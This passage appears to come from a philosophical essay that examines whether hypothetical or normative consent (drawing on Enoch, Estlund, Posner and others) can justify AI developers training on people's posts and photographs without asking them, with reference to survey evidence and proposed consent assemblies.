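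A rule or a government can be legitimate, in the sense of justified, without everyone having a duty to obey it. Canada's government may be legitimate even though an American living in the United States need not follow its laws. Stark argues that hypothetical consent can establish legitimacy, and leaves other arguments to establish the duty to obey. Rawls similarly held that citizens must obey just institutions because they have a natural duty to support them, although he defended that duty, like other moral principles, by asking what people would choose.

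Dworkin's redundancy objection seems to apply to this reply too. If a rule is legitimate because it is reasonable, we could show that it is reasonable without mentioning consent. Stark answers that this gets the order of explanation backwards. For example, banning hearts on the first trick of a card game prevents a player from losing the hand through an unlucky deal, so people who want a game of skill would choose the ban. There is no further fact about whether the ban is reasonable, because a reasonable card rule just is one that good players would choose.

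This answer depends on who counts as a good player, which Stark admits is open to dispute. Someone who plays for the thrill of chance would choose different rules. The argument also assumes that people are moral equals who may not coerce one another for their own ends, and that neither God nor nature provides an independent standard of justice.

On Stark's reply, if suitably described people would choose a rule allowing AI training on certain terms, a legislature has a reason to adopt it. This does not show that Ana gave the developer permission or released it from any duty. The people in these arguments are also idealised, with whatever knowledge and motives the theorist gives them, and the real Ana might have refused.

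### Agreement to whatever is efficient

Richard Posner, an American judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, made bolder use of idealised agreement. He argued that judges should choose the rules that create the most wealth. In one of his examples, making drivers pay only for accidents they cause carelessly costs less overall than making them pay for every accident they cause. Insurance is then cheaper, so drivers would have agreed to this rule in advance. Posner held that this hypothetical agreement helps justify applying the rule even to a driver whom a careful motorist later injures.

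Posner justified efficient rules both by their efficiency and by the fact that rational people would consent to them. The philosopher Jules Coleman replied that the second justification added nothing to the first, as Craswell (1992) recounts in *Efficiency and Rational Bargaining in Contractual Settings*.

Brudney (1991), in *Hypothetical consent and moral force*, argues that hypothetical consent, as writers on law and economics use it, has "no moral force whatever". He looks to Rawls and T. M. Scanlon for the conditions under which an argument from hypothetical consent would have force. He then criticises Judge Frank Easterbrook's majority opinion in *Flamm v. Eberstadt* (1987), a case about a company that resisted a takeover without telling its shareholders that it was looking for another buyer. Wennberg (2003), in *Modeling Hypothetical Consent*, points out that by then judges as well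 as academics were using hypothetical consent arguments, including in court opinions.

The weakness in Posner's argument is that his drivers all agree only because the rule leaves them better off on average. A pedestrian who never buys car insurance gains nothing from cheaper premiums and might well refuse. We could count her as agreeing because the rule benefits people in general, but then her "consent" is only another name for that benefit. A developer who says everyone would agree to AI training because society gains from better models is making the same kind of argument.

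### Two worries and a five-step argument

*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) offers a narrower defence. It opens with examples that include the unconscious patient who needs blood and a man about to cross a bridge that he does not know is unsafe. You share no language with the man, so you hold him back despite his plain refusal, because he would agree if he knew about the bridge. In both cases, what the person would have wanted seems to matter. Enoch takes this impression seriously but thinks it faces two worries, both present in Dworkin's objection.

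One worry is that consent is a normative power, meaning a power to change what others are permitted to do, and it has no effect until someone uses it. On this view, the fact that a person would have agreed to an AI use does not give anyone permission for it, just as a runner who would have won in better shoes does not get the medal.

The other worry is that hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the person's reasons for consenting. The patient would agree to a transfusion because she is afraid of death and wants to go on with her projects. Those facts already give the doctor reason to treat her. Enoch sets this out as the Transitivity Argument, in which the "upshot" is whatever the consent is supposed to establish, for example that the transfusion is permissible.

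1. The upshot holds in virtue of hypothetical consent.
2. The person would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the upshot holds in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the upshot.

To reject the second step, we would have to say that nothing explains the patient's hypothetical yes. Enoch finds this implausible because the point of asking what she would say if she were conscious is that she could then respond to her reasons. Rejecting the third step would also need a good explanation. But he notes that the argument may use "in virtue of" in two senses. Suppose the patient would say yes only because she blindly obeys doctors. Her obedience would cause her to consent, but it would not be a good reason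 for the transfusion.

His main reply accepts the first four steps but rejects the move to the fifth, using a comparison with science. Whether a substance dissolves in water depends on its physical structure, and several different structures can make it soluble. Suppose a plant takes up a mineral because the mineral is soluble. Solubility explains this better than the mineral's particular structure does, since a mineral with another soluble structure would have reached the roots too. So solubility explains the uptake even though it depends on something more basic.

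A dentist who has your consent does not usually need to know why you gave it. Hypothetical consent may work the same way. A patient who cannot be asked about treatment might want to live out of fear, enjoyment of life, duty to her family, or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her whatever her reason, but may not treat her if she would have refused, then what matters is that she would have agreed.

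This reply shows only that hypothetical consent could matter. Anyone who relies on it must still show that the person's reasons for agreeing make no difference in the case at hand. Enoch thinks that conditions such as "if she were conscious" or "if he knew about the bridge" may meet this requirement. "If she were rational" is more doubtful, because asking what a fully rational person would accept may only be asking what there is good reason to do. He considers normative consent, which concerns what a person ought to agree to, especially vulnerable to this objection. Posner's argument has a similar difficulty, because all his drivers agree for the same reason.

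Hypothetical consent might also matter without making anything permissible. Enoch notes that even if boxing is wrong, punching someone who agreed to a match is less wrong than punching someone who did not. By the same reasoning, a developer who correctly guessed that Ana would say yes may have wronged her less than one who guessed incorrectly, even though neither had permission.

### When a hypothetical can replace the real thing

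Enoch answers the remaining worry, about unused powers, by asking more generally when a hypothetical version of something is good enough. His test is whether the hypothetical version serves the purpose for which we wanted the real thing. Hypothetical water fails this test, for example, because we want water to quench thirst and hypothetical water can't do that.

Suppose someone holds that being red is just looking red, and then notices that a white wall looks red at sunset. They may decide that red things are those that would look red to normal observers in good light. Whether this is a fair correction or a dodge of the counterexample depends on why they linked colour to appearance. If their reason was about how things actually look to people, the correction abandons that reason.

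To apply the test to consent, we need to know why actual consent matters. Enoch expects the answer to vary by setting, and he looks for it by comparing five patients who need a blood transfusion to survive. Two are Christian Scientists who refuse blood on religious grounds, and two are very anxious about needles.

| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion | Enoch's judgment on giving it |
|---|---|---|
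| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses because of her faith | Unsure, but more troubling than treating the conscious anxious patient |
| Conscious anxious patient | Refuses because of the needle | Unsure |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse because of her faith | Unsure, but more troubling than treating the other unconscious patients |
| Unconscious anxious patient | Would refuse because of the needle | Permissible |
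| Plain unconscious patient | Would gladly agree | Permissible, perhaps required |

Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the unconscious anxious patient even though he would have refused. The unconscious Christian Scientist would have refused too, so whether someone would have agreed cannot by itself explain these judgments. Asking what the patients would want if they were rational doesn't help, since we can suppose that he would then lose his fear and she would lose her faith. Asking who would be grateful afterwards doesn't help either. Even if the Christian Scientist were later happy that she had received blood, giving it to her would have been more serious than giving it to the anxious patient.

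According to Enoch, the difference is how deep the objection goes. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of higher-order desires, or desires about one's own desires. The anxious patient wants to avoid the needle, but may also wish that this fear did not control him. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse blood, wants to go on wanting this, and sees her faith as part of who she is. Enoch calls treating her against that commitment an "assault on the self". To learn what respect for her requires, we should ask what she would agree to under conditions that bring out the commitments she identifies with and filter out desires she would rather not have.

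The tort scholar Kenneth Simons (not the A. John Simmons of the board-meeting example) sees some force in this distinction but argues in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law* that the law should ignore it. He thinks that if there is adequate proof that an unconscious patient did not want blood under any circumstances, doctors should respect that wish, whether it came from faith or fear. He would hold a doctor liable for battery for ignoring a form in which an anxious patient clearly refused a transfusion.

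A signed form is not a direct counterexample to Enoch's view, because the patient who signed it had made a decision, and Enoch explains separately why decisions matter. But Simons seems right about how institutions should behave. Somebody has to judge which of a patient's desires are deep, and Enoch accepts that we may not want the state to decide which parts of a citizen's self are central and which are peripheral. A company would be an even worse judge if it profits from finding an objection superficial.

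### The salt on the table

Enoch begins explaining why decisions matter with an example from a family dinner. His daughter, who worries about his health, sometimes withholds the salt when he asks for it. He appreciates her concern. But if he insists that it is his body and his life, and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy.

No deep commitment is at stake here, and eating bland potatoes doesn't stop him from shaping his own life. The daughter wrongs him because he should have the last word on the salt on his dinner. Enoch calls this concern sovereignty. He distinguishes it from nonalienation, the concern that people should be able to live, and be treated, in line with their own deep commitments. Actual consent can protect either or both.

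The water test gives two results, depending on why we want consent. If we want it for the sake of nonalienation, we want to avoid treating a person in ways that go against what she most cares about. Hypothetical consent can serve this purpose, because we can learn how to avoid such treatment from what she would agree to under suitable conditions. If we want consent for the sake of sovereignty, the person herself has to decide, and what she would have decided can't replace a decision she hasn't made. For this purpose hypothetical consent is as useless as hypothetical water, and Dworkin's objection succeeds.

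This helps explain the judgments about the patients. The conscious anxious patient has made a decision, so treating him violates his sovereignty. Treating the conscious Christian Scientist violates her sovereignty and also goes against her deep commitments. Enoch thinks sovereignty no longer matters in the same way once the patients are unconscious, since they cannot decide anything. That removes the main objection to treating the anxious patient, but treating the Christian Scientist would still go against her commitments.

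In the dinner-table example, the father has said what he wants and his daughter overrides him. Ana never made a decision about AI training that anyone could override, so her case is closer to Enoch's example of a dictatorship that governs in line with everyone's deep commitments but gives nobody a say. Enoch concedes that this fit would count in the dictatorship's favour, but it would still be a dictatorship, and he concludes that hypothetical consent cannot make political authority legitimate. His conclusion conflicts with Stark's view, although Stark means something weaker by "legitimate" and does not claim that hypothetical consent permits a state to coerce anyone.

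Sovereignty leaves a little room for guessing what someone meant by a decision, which is different from supplying a decision she never made. Suppose a composer has apparently made a mistake in a score. Enoch thinks that someone who corrects it may be respecting her sovereignty, because they are carrying out what she decided to write. They can no longer say this if she insists that the note is right, even if the correction suits her deeper musical commitments.

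A person can also have both kinds of autonomy but lack the link between them. *How nudging upsets autonomy*, a later paper by Enoch, applies the distinction to nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option. A nudge need not violate sovereignty, because the person still chooses, or nonalienation, because the result may suit her commitments. But it breaks the link between the two, so her having the say is no longer the reason the result suits her. Developers' defaults raise the same concern. If Ana leaves a pre-ticked box alone and the setting suits her, that may be because the developer guessed well, not because she had the say.

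### A colleague who would have lent the book

*Hypothetical Consent Reconsidered*, an unpublished paper by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil that Enoch discusses in a footnote, gives an example that makes the result harder to apply. You want to borrow a book from a colleague who is away. He would gladly lend it if you asked, but he would resent your taking it without asking.

Even when you can predict with complete confidence that the book's owner would say yes, taking the book without asking still seems wrong. His predicted yes is to lending the book to someone who has asked him. He never said you could take it without asking, and he would not say so.

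Enoch suggests that we may need a different hypothetical question for such cases. We can ask what an ideal adviser to the colleague would want others to do to him as things stand. The adviser would know that nobody has asked the colleague and that he would resent losing the book, so the adviser would presumably tell you to leave it on the shelf.

Much depends on why the colleague would mind. If he is just touchy about his shelves and wishes he weren't, his resentment is rather like the fear of needles, and the main reason to leave the book alone is that it is his to lend. But if he cares about people asking before they use his things, and is glad that he cares, taking the book without asking would go against one of his commitments, so even nonalienation would require you to ask. Enoch says something similar about sex, where some of people's deepest commitments concern having the final say.

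In another footnote, Enoch describes almost the reverse case. A patient badly wants to survive but believes her religion forbids her to consent to a transfusion, though not necessarily to receive one. If a doctor asked her, she would say no, yet she might not mind if he went ahead without asking. Enoch does not know what the doctor should do, or even what the patient is most deeply committed to.

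Both examples matter to a developer who wants to rely on surveys or a model of Ana's behaviour instead of asking her. The developer needs to know whether Ana would mind not being asked, and a survey about whether she would agree if asked does not measure that. Even a favourable answer would leave open whether the decision was hers.

### A believer who would have given in

Enoch also answers the objection that only a person's deep commitments matter, which would again make hypothetical consent redundant. His first answer is that it doesn't matter which particular commitment the person has. A Jehovah's Witness has the same claim on the doctor as a Christian Scientist, and the doctor need not think that either faith gives anyone a good reason to refuse treatment. The doctor's reason is that the patient would not have consented, and respecting this is a way of respecting her autonomy. Enoch adds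 that if someone still sees deep commitments and hypothetical consent as rivals, he is tempted to say that he no longer cares which of them wins.

Enoch then describes a case in which a person's deep commitments conflict with what he would choose. A weak-willed Christian Scientist is as committed to his faith as anyone, but when he is close to death he gives in to temptation and asks for a blood transfusion. If he is conscious and asks, Enoch thinks the doctors should give it to him, perhaps because he has the final say. The case is harder if he is unconscious but would have asked if awake. His deep commitments then count against the transfusion, while a correct prediction of his choice counts in favour of it.

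Enoch is unsure what to do about this patient, but he is inclined to think the case differs both from one where a believer would have held firm and from one where the patient has no religious objection. If he is right, commitments and hypothetical consent each make some difference. Hypothetical consent is then not redundant, but predictions become less useful. A developer could have a model that predicts people's choices perfectly and still not know whether acting on a prediction would honour someone's values or take advantage of a weak moment. Suppose Ana has given up meat on principle but would order a burger if she were hungry enough. An accurate prediction of that order is poor evidence that buying her burgers respects what she cares about.

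Sometimes the commitments are open to question. People form adaptive preferences by adjusting to the limited options they have. In a 2020 paper, Enoch argues that these preferences are less than fully autonomous when injustice causes them. A woman who has learned from years of mistreatment that her wishes count for nothing may sincerely agree to almost anything, so her agreement is weaker evidence of nonalienation than it looks. But Enoch draws only tentative political conclusions, partly because of the value of sovereignty. If others could set aside her choices whenever they suspected an unjust cause, she would have even less say.

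### Which concern, and is it possible to ask?

Anyone who wants to use AI on the ground that a person would have agreed therefore needs to know which concern consent protects in this case and whether they can ask the person.

Uses that look alike can raise different concerns. If Ana's assistant replaces one brand of flour with another, the change is unlikely to conflict with her deep commitments, but she may still want to decide what goes into her kitchen. If it buys meat, it goes against a principle she identifies with. When a developer trains on a photograph of her face, both concerns may apply, depending on what she cares about and whether the use is hers to refuse. Evidence about her values helps with nonalienation in all these cases, but however good the evidence is, it does not give her a say.

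Asking matters because it is the only way to get an actual decision. American tort law, as Simons presents it, applies a similar rule to bodily contact. You may tap a stranger on the shoulder in a cinema to ask her to turn off her phone. If you are camping with an acquaintance who has fallen asleep, you may briefly padlock the cabin to keep him safe while you speak to drunken neighbours. In both cases you have no reason to think the person would object, and you are justified in going ahead without asking. Simons insists that going ahead without asking must be justified because otherwise a nurse could treat patients according to what the typical patient prefers, even when it would be easy to ask.

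The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Simons quotes, sets stricter conditions for relying on a person's disposition to consent. The evidence that she would agree must be overwhelming, there must be no time to ask her, and the act must be necessary to save her from serious loss or harm, not merely to benefit her. His example is pushing someone out of the path of a truck when there is no time to shout a warning. The unconscious patient who needs blood usually meets these conditions if nothing suggests she would refuse. Programs that predict what such patients would choose are meant for use when nobody can ask them.

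Being unable to ask someone does not always justify relying on what they would have agreed to. Enoch points out that a person's unconsciousness can make it easier to justify giving them a transfusion, but never to justify having sex with them, partly because sovereignty matters much more in sex and partly because the doctor acts for the patient's good. A developer who crawled Ana's forum and cannot trace her is like the doctor only in being unable to ask. The developer wants her photograph for a model that will mostly serve other people, and building the model without it would not harm her. Under Feinberg's conditions, the fact that she would probably have agreed does not excuse using it.

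## Would people have agreed to AI training, and should they have?

A developer who never asked Ana may still insist that she would have said yes. No one can check this until the developer specifies when she would have been asked, what she would have been told and what terms she would have been offered, because her answer could change with any of these.

### Three questions for Ana

Suppose the forum had asked Ana in 2012, as she uploaded the photograph of herself with the plum cake, whether researchers could use it to teach computers to recognise food. She would probably have agreed without much thought. Agreeing would have required nothing more of her, the research would have sounded useful, and she had never heard of a program that could make pictures.

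Suppose the developer writes to her in 2026, asking to train a commercial image model on the photograph. It explains that customers will use the model to make advertisements and that it will not be able to remove the photograph's influence later. It offers no payment or credit. She may well refuse.

In a third version, the developer gives the same explanation but also offers her €20 and a credit, and mentions that most of the forum's old members have already accepted. Ana might agree, either because €20 is more than she expected to earn from a cake or because holding out alone seems pointless.

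All three predictions could be right, so "Ana would have agreed" is incomplete until the developer says which question it means. The developer should not pick the most convenient question, but one that describes its actual use of her work and the terms it actually gave her. If it paid her nothing, it can't rely on what she would have accepted for €20, just as a guest who takes a bottle of wine can't defend himself by saying that his host would have sold it to him.

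It is harder to say at what date we should imagine asking people for consent. Forbrukerrådet (2025), Norway's consumer council, argued in a letter to Meta that people who had shared personal data with the company earlier could not reasonably have expected it to be used for AI training. If that is right, Ana's answer to a question about image models in 2012 would have depended more on what she could imagine than on what she wanted. Her answer today would be better informed, but it might not last. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), a study of creative workers, found that people's decisions about consent may change as the technology advances. Some of the workers thought nobody needed their consent, because their employers owned what they made at work.

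Whether other people consent matters most to those who will compete with the model. Suppose a developer offers 1,000 illustrators €50 each to train on their work, and the model will cost each of them €2,000 in lost commissions. One refusal would barely change the model, so each illustrator is €50 better off accepting, whatever the others do. But if they all accept, each ends up €1,950 worse off. The developer could truthfully say that each illustrator would have agreed if asked separately, even though they would all have voted against the scheme as a group.

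### What people say in surveys

In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 76 practitioners (people who research or build AI) and 212 members of the public whether companies "should be able to train models on publicly available data", such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent".

| Group | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 90% | 4% |
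| Practitioners | 64% | 31% |

These percentages come from small groups, so the 4% of the public group in favour is eight or nine people. In 2025, Loakman and Lin collected answers to their English-only survey through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. Most respondents lived in Europe, over half were millennials, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. The sample also seems to lean against AI, since only 10% of the public group had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 17% in a much larger Pew Research Center survey of US adults. The 90% figure therefore can't be taken as the share of any country's population.

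The wording matters as much as the sample. Loakman and Lin asked what companies should be able to do, not how people would respond to a request. Most of us would lend a ladder to a neighbour who asked, even though we think neighbours should not be able to take it without asking. Similarly, some of the 90% might agree to training if a developer approached them. When discussing the results, Loakman and Lin treat the question as one about copyright holders, but the wording doesn't mention copyright or specify whose consent companies would need. A respondent thinking about YouTube videos could have had in mind the person who filmed them or the people who appear in them.

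The survey is better evidence on whether people want to be asked. The colleague would lend his book, but he resents people taking it without asking. A developer who relies on hypothetical consent has not asked anyone either, and nearly all the public respondents thought companies should not be able to do this.

noyb (2025), the privacy group that campaigns against Meta's use of legitimate interests, commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training. The figure was 10% among men and 4% among women. noyb had already sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action, so it had an interest in a low number. It also set a high bar by counting people who "want" the use. Few people want their bank to keep a copy of their passport, but most will agree to it. The share of users who would have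 accepted training if Meta had asked could be well above 7%.

A Swiss experiment produced almost the opposite result. For *Trust by Context, Not by Design*, Wildemann and Ambach (2026) built a chatbot that answered questions about upcoming Swiss ballots. Participants asked it two or three questions, then decided whether to donate the anonymised conversation to help train an open-source Swiss model. Of the 205 people in the final sample, 91.7% agreed to donate it.

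Wildemann and Ambach tested whether better information or more control would persuade people to donate. Some participants saw a label, like those on food packaging, that summarised where the model came from and how it protected data. Some had to fill in a dashboard of settings before they decided, some got both, and some got neither. Neither the label nor the dashboard detectably changed how many people donated, partly because so many agreed anyway. But those who had the dashboard used it to set limits. They could choose, for example, whether to share whole conversations or only general topics, whether to allow commercial use, and how long anyone could keep the data. In written answers, participants said they wanted to improve AI tools, support democracy or help research.

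Wildemann and Ambach simulated the donation and told participants so only at the end. About half the sample came from LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts, and these people may be unusually willing to help researchers. Participants were also giving away a few questions they had just typed, whereas Meta wanted years of posts and photographs.

The Swiss and German surveys differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference explains the gap between 92% and 7%. It might be the recipient, the kind of data, the wording, or that one group was responding to a request. To find out, researchers would have to vary one of these at a time. Payment may matter too. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) reports that marketplaces can make people more willing to share such data even at low prices, though its participants were X users asked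 about sharing with university researchers, not AI developers.

Learning more about training could also turn people against it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, describes "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data from training if they had enough information and a chance to decide. One interviewee, Maddie, had realised that everything she had published, including her research blogs, was now training data and that she had no say in this. Some of this evidence is second-hand, because interviewees were also predicting what less informed people would do.

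None of these results supports a general claim that people would have agreed to commercial training on their old posts. The Swiss result does suggest that many people will contribute if they are asked and support the purpose, but the settings they chose suggest that their consent has limits.

### Billions of authors

A developer may reply that it has to rely on predictions because nobody can ask billions of authors. Many wrote under pseudonyms, some have changed their email addresses, and some have died. Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient for consent, so they act on what she would have agreed to, and perhaps developers may do the same with people they can't reach.

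But most of these authors can decide, and it would just be expensive for the developer to ask them. An unconscious patient loses nothing if the doctor decides for her now, since she couldn't have decided herself, whereas Ana could decide about her photograph this afternoon. The doctor also can't treat someone else instead, but the developer can ask the people it can reach and train on what they agree to provide. The resulting model might be worse, but the developer and its customers would bear that loss.

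The developer also chose the scale that makes asking so difficult. A company that wants to borrow one car has to ask the owner, and deciding to borrow a million cars doesn't give it a right to skip asking. Some companies could ask anyway. Meta told its European users about AI training by email and in-app notification. In noyb's survey, only 39% of Facebook users remembered the email and 40% of Instagram users the notification, so many people would probably have missed a question too. But Meta could have left out the posts of anyone who didn't answer.

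The difficulty of asking people better supports the argument that consent is unnecessary. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million Reddit posts to find out what harms people attribute to AI. They could hardly have written to every author. They acknowledge that public posts do not amount to implicit consent to research, and justify their study in other ways. Ethics boards generally do not require review for public data that contains no identifying information. The researchers also paraphrased quotations from posts, published summaries instead of the originals, and used a service that guaranteed not to train on the data. A developer could similarly explain why its use of data is acceptable without consent and how it has protected people.

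### Asking a few people on behalf of everyone

*From Clicks to Consensus*, the paper that proposed an assembly on uploaded photographs, offers another way to deal with the number of people who would have to be asked. A regulator would put the question to a small group that resembles the population instead of asking each person separately. The model is the citizens' assembly, which Ireland has used for abortion and France for climate policy. Organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. From those who accept, they choose a panel of roughly 30 to 200 with a mix of ages, incomes and backgrounds similar to the population's.

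In a consent assembly, members would first learn about the proposed use from companies, lawyers, technical experts and campaigners. They would then discuss it and accept it, reject it or accept it with conditions, such as a limit on how long companies may keep the data. The paper suggests passing on a recommendation only if at least 75% of members support it, and calling a new assembly when the technology changes. Organisers might also select members for their views on privacy, and hold separate assemblies for groups that AI systems have often harmed.

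The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical start-up that offers to pay several platforms for their users' photographs. The users had accepted terms that allowed "sharing data with third parties" before image models existed. The platforms are unsure whether this is enough, so they ask for an assembly. Its members refuse, saying that the users could not have had this technology in mind when they consented.

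The start-up, the members and their refusal are all invented. An outside expert was asked to check whether the procedure was realistic, but no real group considered the question. In the paper's other scenario, an equally imaginary assembly lets websites use visitors' data to improve their design, on certain conditions. So we can't infer from the refusal how Ana or anyone else would vote.

A real assembly could provide better evidence than a survey, because its members would have time to learn what training involves and could propose terms of their own. It would also suit people like the illustrators, who need to decide together. But with a threshold of 75%, up to a quarter of the members could object and be outvoted. The assembly's decision could bind Ana only if the law gave it that power, as the law does for a jury. Under the paper's proposal, regulators would use assemblies' decisions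 to set default rules, which doesn't require claiming that every individual has agreed.

### The flight attendant

Even if Ana would have refused, the developer could argue that she ought to have agreed, and that her refusal would therefore not have counted. This argument relies on normative consent, an idea the philosopher David Estlund developed to explain political authority. Governments face what Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, calls "the problem of massive nonconsent", and developers who train on the web face much the same problem.

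Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, begins by observing that philosophers who think authority requires consent accept that a yes can be void, for example if someone gave it under threat, but treat a no as effective whatever the reasons for it. Estlund asks why a no can't be void too.

In Estlund's example, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant is trying to help the injured. She tells a passenger, Joe, "I need you to do as I say!" It would be wrong of Joe not to agree. But if her authority over him required his consent, he could escape it by wrongly refusing. Estlund finds this implausible. He holds that Joe's refusal is null, so Joe has the same duty to obey as if he had agreed.

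Joe has a duty to obey the flight attendant as well as a duty to help. Suppose she sends him for bandages when he rightly thinks he should look for fresh water first. Estlund thinks Joe must normally fetch the bandages anyway, because she has authority over him and is not merely advising him.

A developer could adapt the argument to training as follows.

1. Training on public posts brings a large benefit to the public.
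2. It costs each author very little.
3. People ought to agree to something that greatly benefits others and costs them very little.
4. So it would be wrong for Ana to refuse.
5. A wrongful refusal has no effect.
6. If Ana's refusal would have had no effect, it doesn't matter that nobody asked her.
7. So the developer may use her posts as if she had agreed.

### Who gains, and what it costs

The first premise is plausible for some models. When Meta sought to train on Europeans' public posts, it said it needed the posts so that its AI would reflect the "languages, geography and cultural references" of its users there, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. A model trained on little Norwegian will probably serve Norwegians badly, so people who want a better one have a reason to contribute.

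However, some of the benefits go to the developer rather than the public. The flight attendant wants Joe's help for the injured and doesn't profit from it, whereas Max Schrems, noyb's chairman, described Meta's aim as a competitive advantage over AI companies that lack its data. A business can profit and still benefit the public, as bakers do, but we do not think that people have a duty to give bakers free flour. To argue that Ana has a duty to contribute without pay, the developer would have to show that the benefits reach people like her, perhaps because it releases the model for anyone to use.

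Many people also doubt the benefit. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 56% of the public respondents saw no overall benefit from AI in any of the areas they were asked about. They may be mistaken, and the sample leans against AI. But a duty to agree is less obvious when reasonable people disagree about whether the project is good than it is at the crash site, where nobody doubts that the injured need help.

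Moreover, the large benefit comes from the whole collection of posts, and Ana's photograph adds almost nothing to it. The developer could answer that small contributions add up, as taxes do. That is fair, but it changes the argument to one about Ana's duty to do her share in a common project. Somebody would then have to work out what a fair share is and whether the project needs everyone. If enough other people agree voluntarily, the developer can manage without her.

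The second premise holds for only some posts. Training on Ana's plum cake recipe probably does her no harm, but training on her face may matter to her a great deal, and an illustrator could lose part of her income. The harm can also add up across posts. Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, said in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that Meta planned to use all the public information on users' profiles, including old posts, comments, photographs and videos. A developer that hasn't spoken to the people whose posts it uses doesn't know which of them would be badly affected.

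### Whether she has a duty to say yes to this

People may not have a duty to agree to a particular request, even when agreeing would bring a large benefit with little burden. Frank argues in *Against Normative Consent* (2016) that every supposed duty to consent faces a dilemma.

In some cases the duty to consent has the same content as a duty the person already has. I ought to agree not to kill you for pleasure, but I already have a duty not to, so my agreement adds nothing. In other cases the underlying duty is more general. Suppose I have promised to lend each of my neighbours one garden tool a month. I ought to consent to some loan, but I can choose which tool to lend and when. A neighbour can't take my hedge trimmer on Saturday morning just because I had to agree to lend something.

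Frank applies this to Joe. If obeying the flight attendant is the best way to deal with the emergency, Joe already has a duty to obey her before he agrees to anything, and his promise would only reassure her. Estlund can reply that a duty to help the injured does not by itself require Joe to follow mistaken orders. Frank would answer that whatever gives her authority over Joe does so directly, not because he ought to agree to it.

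The developer has a problem on either side of the dilemma. If Ana already has a duty to let it train on her photograph, it should explain where that duty comes from rather than appeal to her consent. If she has a more general duty to contribute to useful knowledge, she can decide how to fulfil it. She could donate conversations to the Swiss model, write for Wikipedia or teach her neighbour to bake. This second objection is weaker in the plane crash, because Joe has only one flight attendant in front of him and no time to look for another way to help, whereas Ana has plenty of time and alternatives.

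### Whether a wrongful no still counts

Even if Ana has a duty to agree to this very use, the developer still needs the fifth premise, that a wrongful refusal has no effect. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan objected to this step in a 2009 article whose title begins "Oh, but you should have". Even if someone ought to have consented, it doesn't follow that we can treat her as if she had. Promises work the same way. If Ana ought to promise her brother that she will look after his children on Sunday and she refuses, she may have let him down, but he can't hold her to a promise she never made.

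Giving blood saves lives, and for most healthy people it takes an hour and leaves a sore arm. Some people think everyone who can give blood should, but hardly any of them would let a nurse take it from someone who wrongly refused.

Estlund accepts that a refusal often still counts even when it is wrong to refuse. If someone asks to touch you and you ought to agree, they normally still may not touch you until you do. In later work, Estlund adds the example of a neighbour who, out of spite, refuses to let you into his yard to fetch your dog. If the dog is safe and will soon come out by itself, you may have to wait. Estlund tentatively suggests that people have a stronger interest in controlling what others may do to them and their property than in avoiding duties to obey. So a wrongful refusal might not prevent someone from having authority over you, even though it would still forbid them to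 enter your land. Estlund admits that this distinction needs a deeper explanation.

If the distinction holds, it counts against the developer. The developer wants to use Ana's photograph, which is much closer to entering the yard than to telling Joe what to do, as the flight attendant wants to. The developer might say that copying a photograph is less intrusive than walking across someone's lawn, and for a recipe that seems right. But it would then be arguing that Ana has only a weak claim over the recipe, and it could make that argument without appealing to normative consent.

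The sixth premise is about Ana never having refused anything. Ben Saunders, who defends opt-out organ donation, has applied normative consent to people who die without recording a decision. *Normative Consent Is Not Consent* (2012) points out that this shifts the focus from refusing consent to merely not giving it, an important difference from Estlund's theory. Estlund has since defended a similar move. He argues that if refusing would have made no difference, a chance to refuse would have been worth very little, so a person can't escape authority just because she never had that chance. This argument works only if the refusal would have been void, so for anyone who thinks Ana's refusal would have counted, it matters that she never had the chance to refuse.

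### Whether her will plays any part

Critics also object that normative consent bypasses the person's will. It counts Ana as agreeing even if she would have refused, so her wishes seem to play no part. Like other forms of hypothetical consent, it also faces the objection that it is redundant.

Estlund answers the charge of redundancy much as Enoch does. Even if the facts about the crash explain the flight attendant's authority at a deeper level, the wrongness of refusing her can still help explain it. Consent also remains relevant because most refusals have an effect, so learning that this one doesn't, and why, is informative.

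Estlund nevertheless concedes much of what the critics say. The most distinctive part of the theory, that some refusals are void, works against the person's will, and Estlund doesn't see this as a defect. People can still accept or refuse authority wherever either choice would be permissible. Voiding the other refusals may be acceptable in a theory of political authority, but it means the developer can't claim to be respecting Ana's choice. If she would have said no, the developer is overriding her and needs an argument strong enough to justify that.

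A person's own plans can still matter in some versions of the theory. In one of Estlund's later examples, Jen has told Len that she will help him clean the garage on some Saturday soon. Len now proposes tomorrow and asks her to follow his instructions. Whether she ought to agree depends partly on what else she had planned for the day. Similarly, whether Ana ought to agree to training may depend on facts about her life. If she now photographs food for a living and would be helping to build her own competitor, she may refuse without doing anything wrong. Even on Estlund's view, her refusal would stand. The developer can't learn such facts from a picture of a plum cake, so it would have to ask her.

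## Learning preferences from behaviour

For months, Ana's assistant has recorded which recipes she opened, what she bought and which substitutes she sent back. From these records, its developer knows far more about her than it could learn from a photograph. The developer might say that it doesn't need to ask Ana what she wants, because it can already tell from her behaviour.

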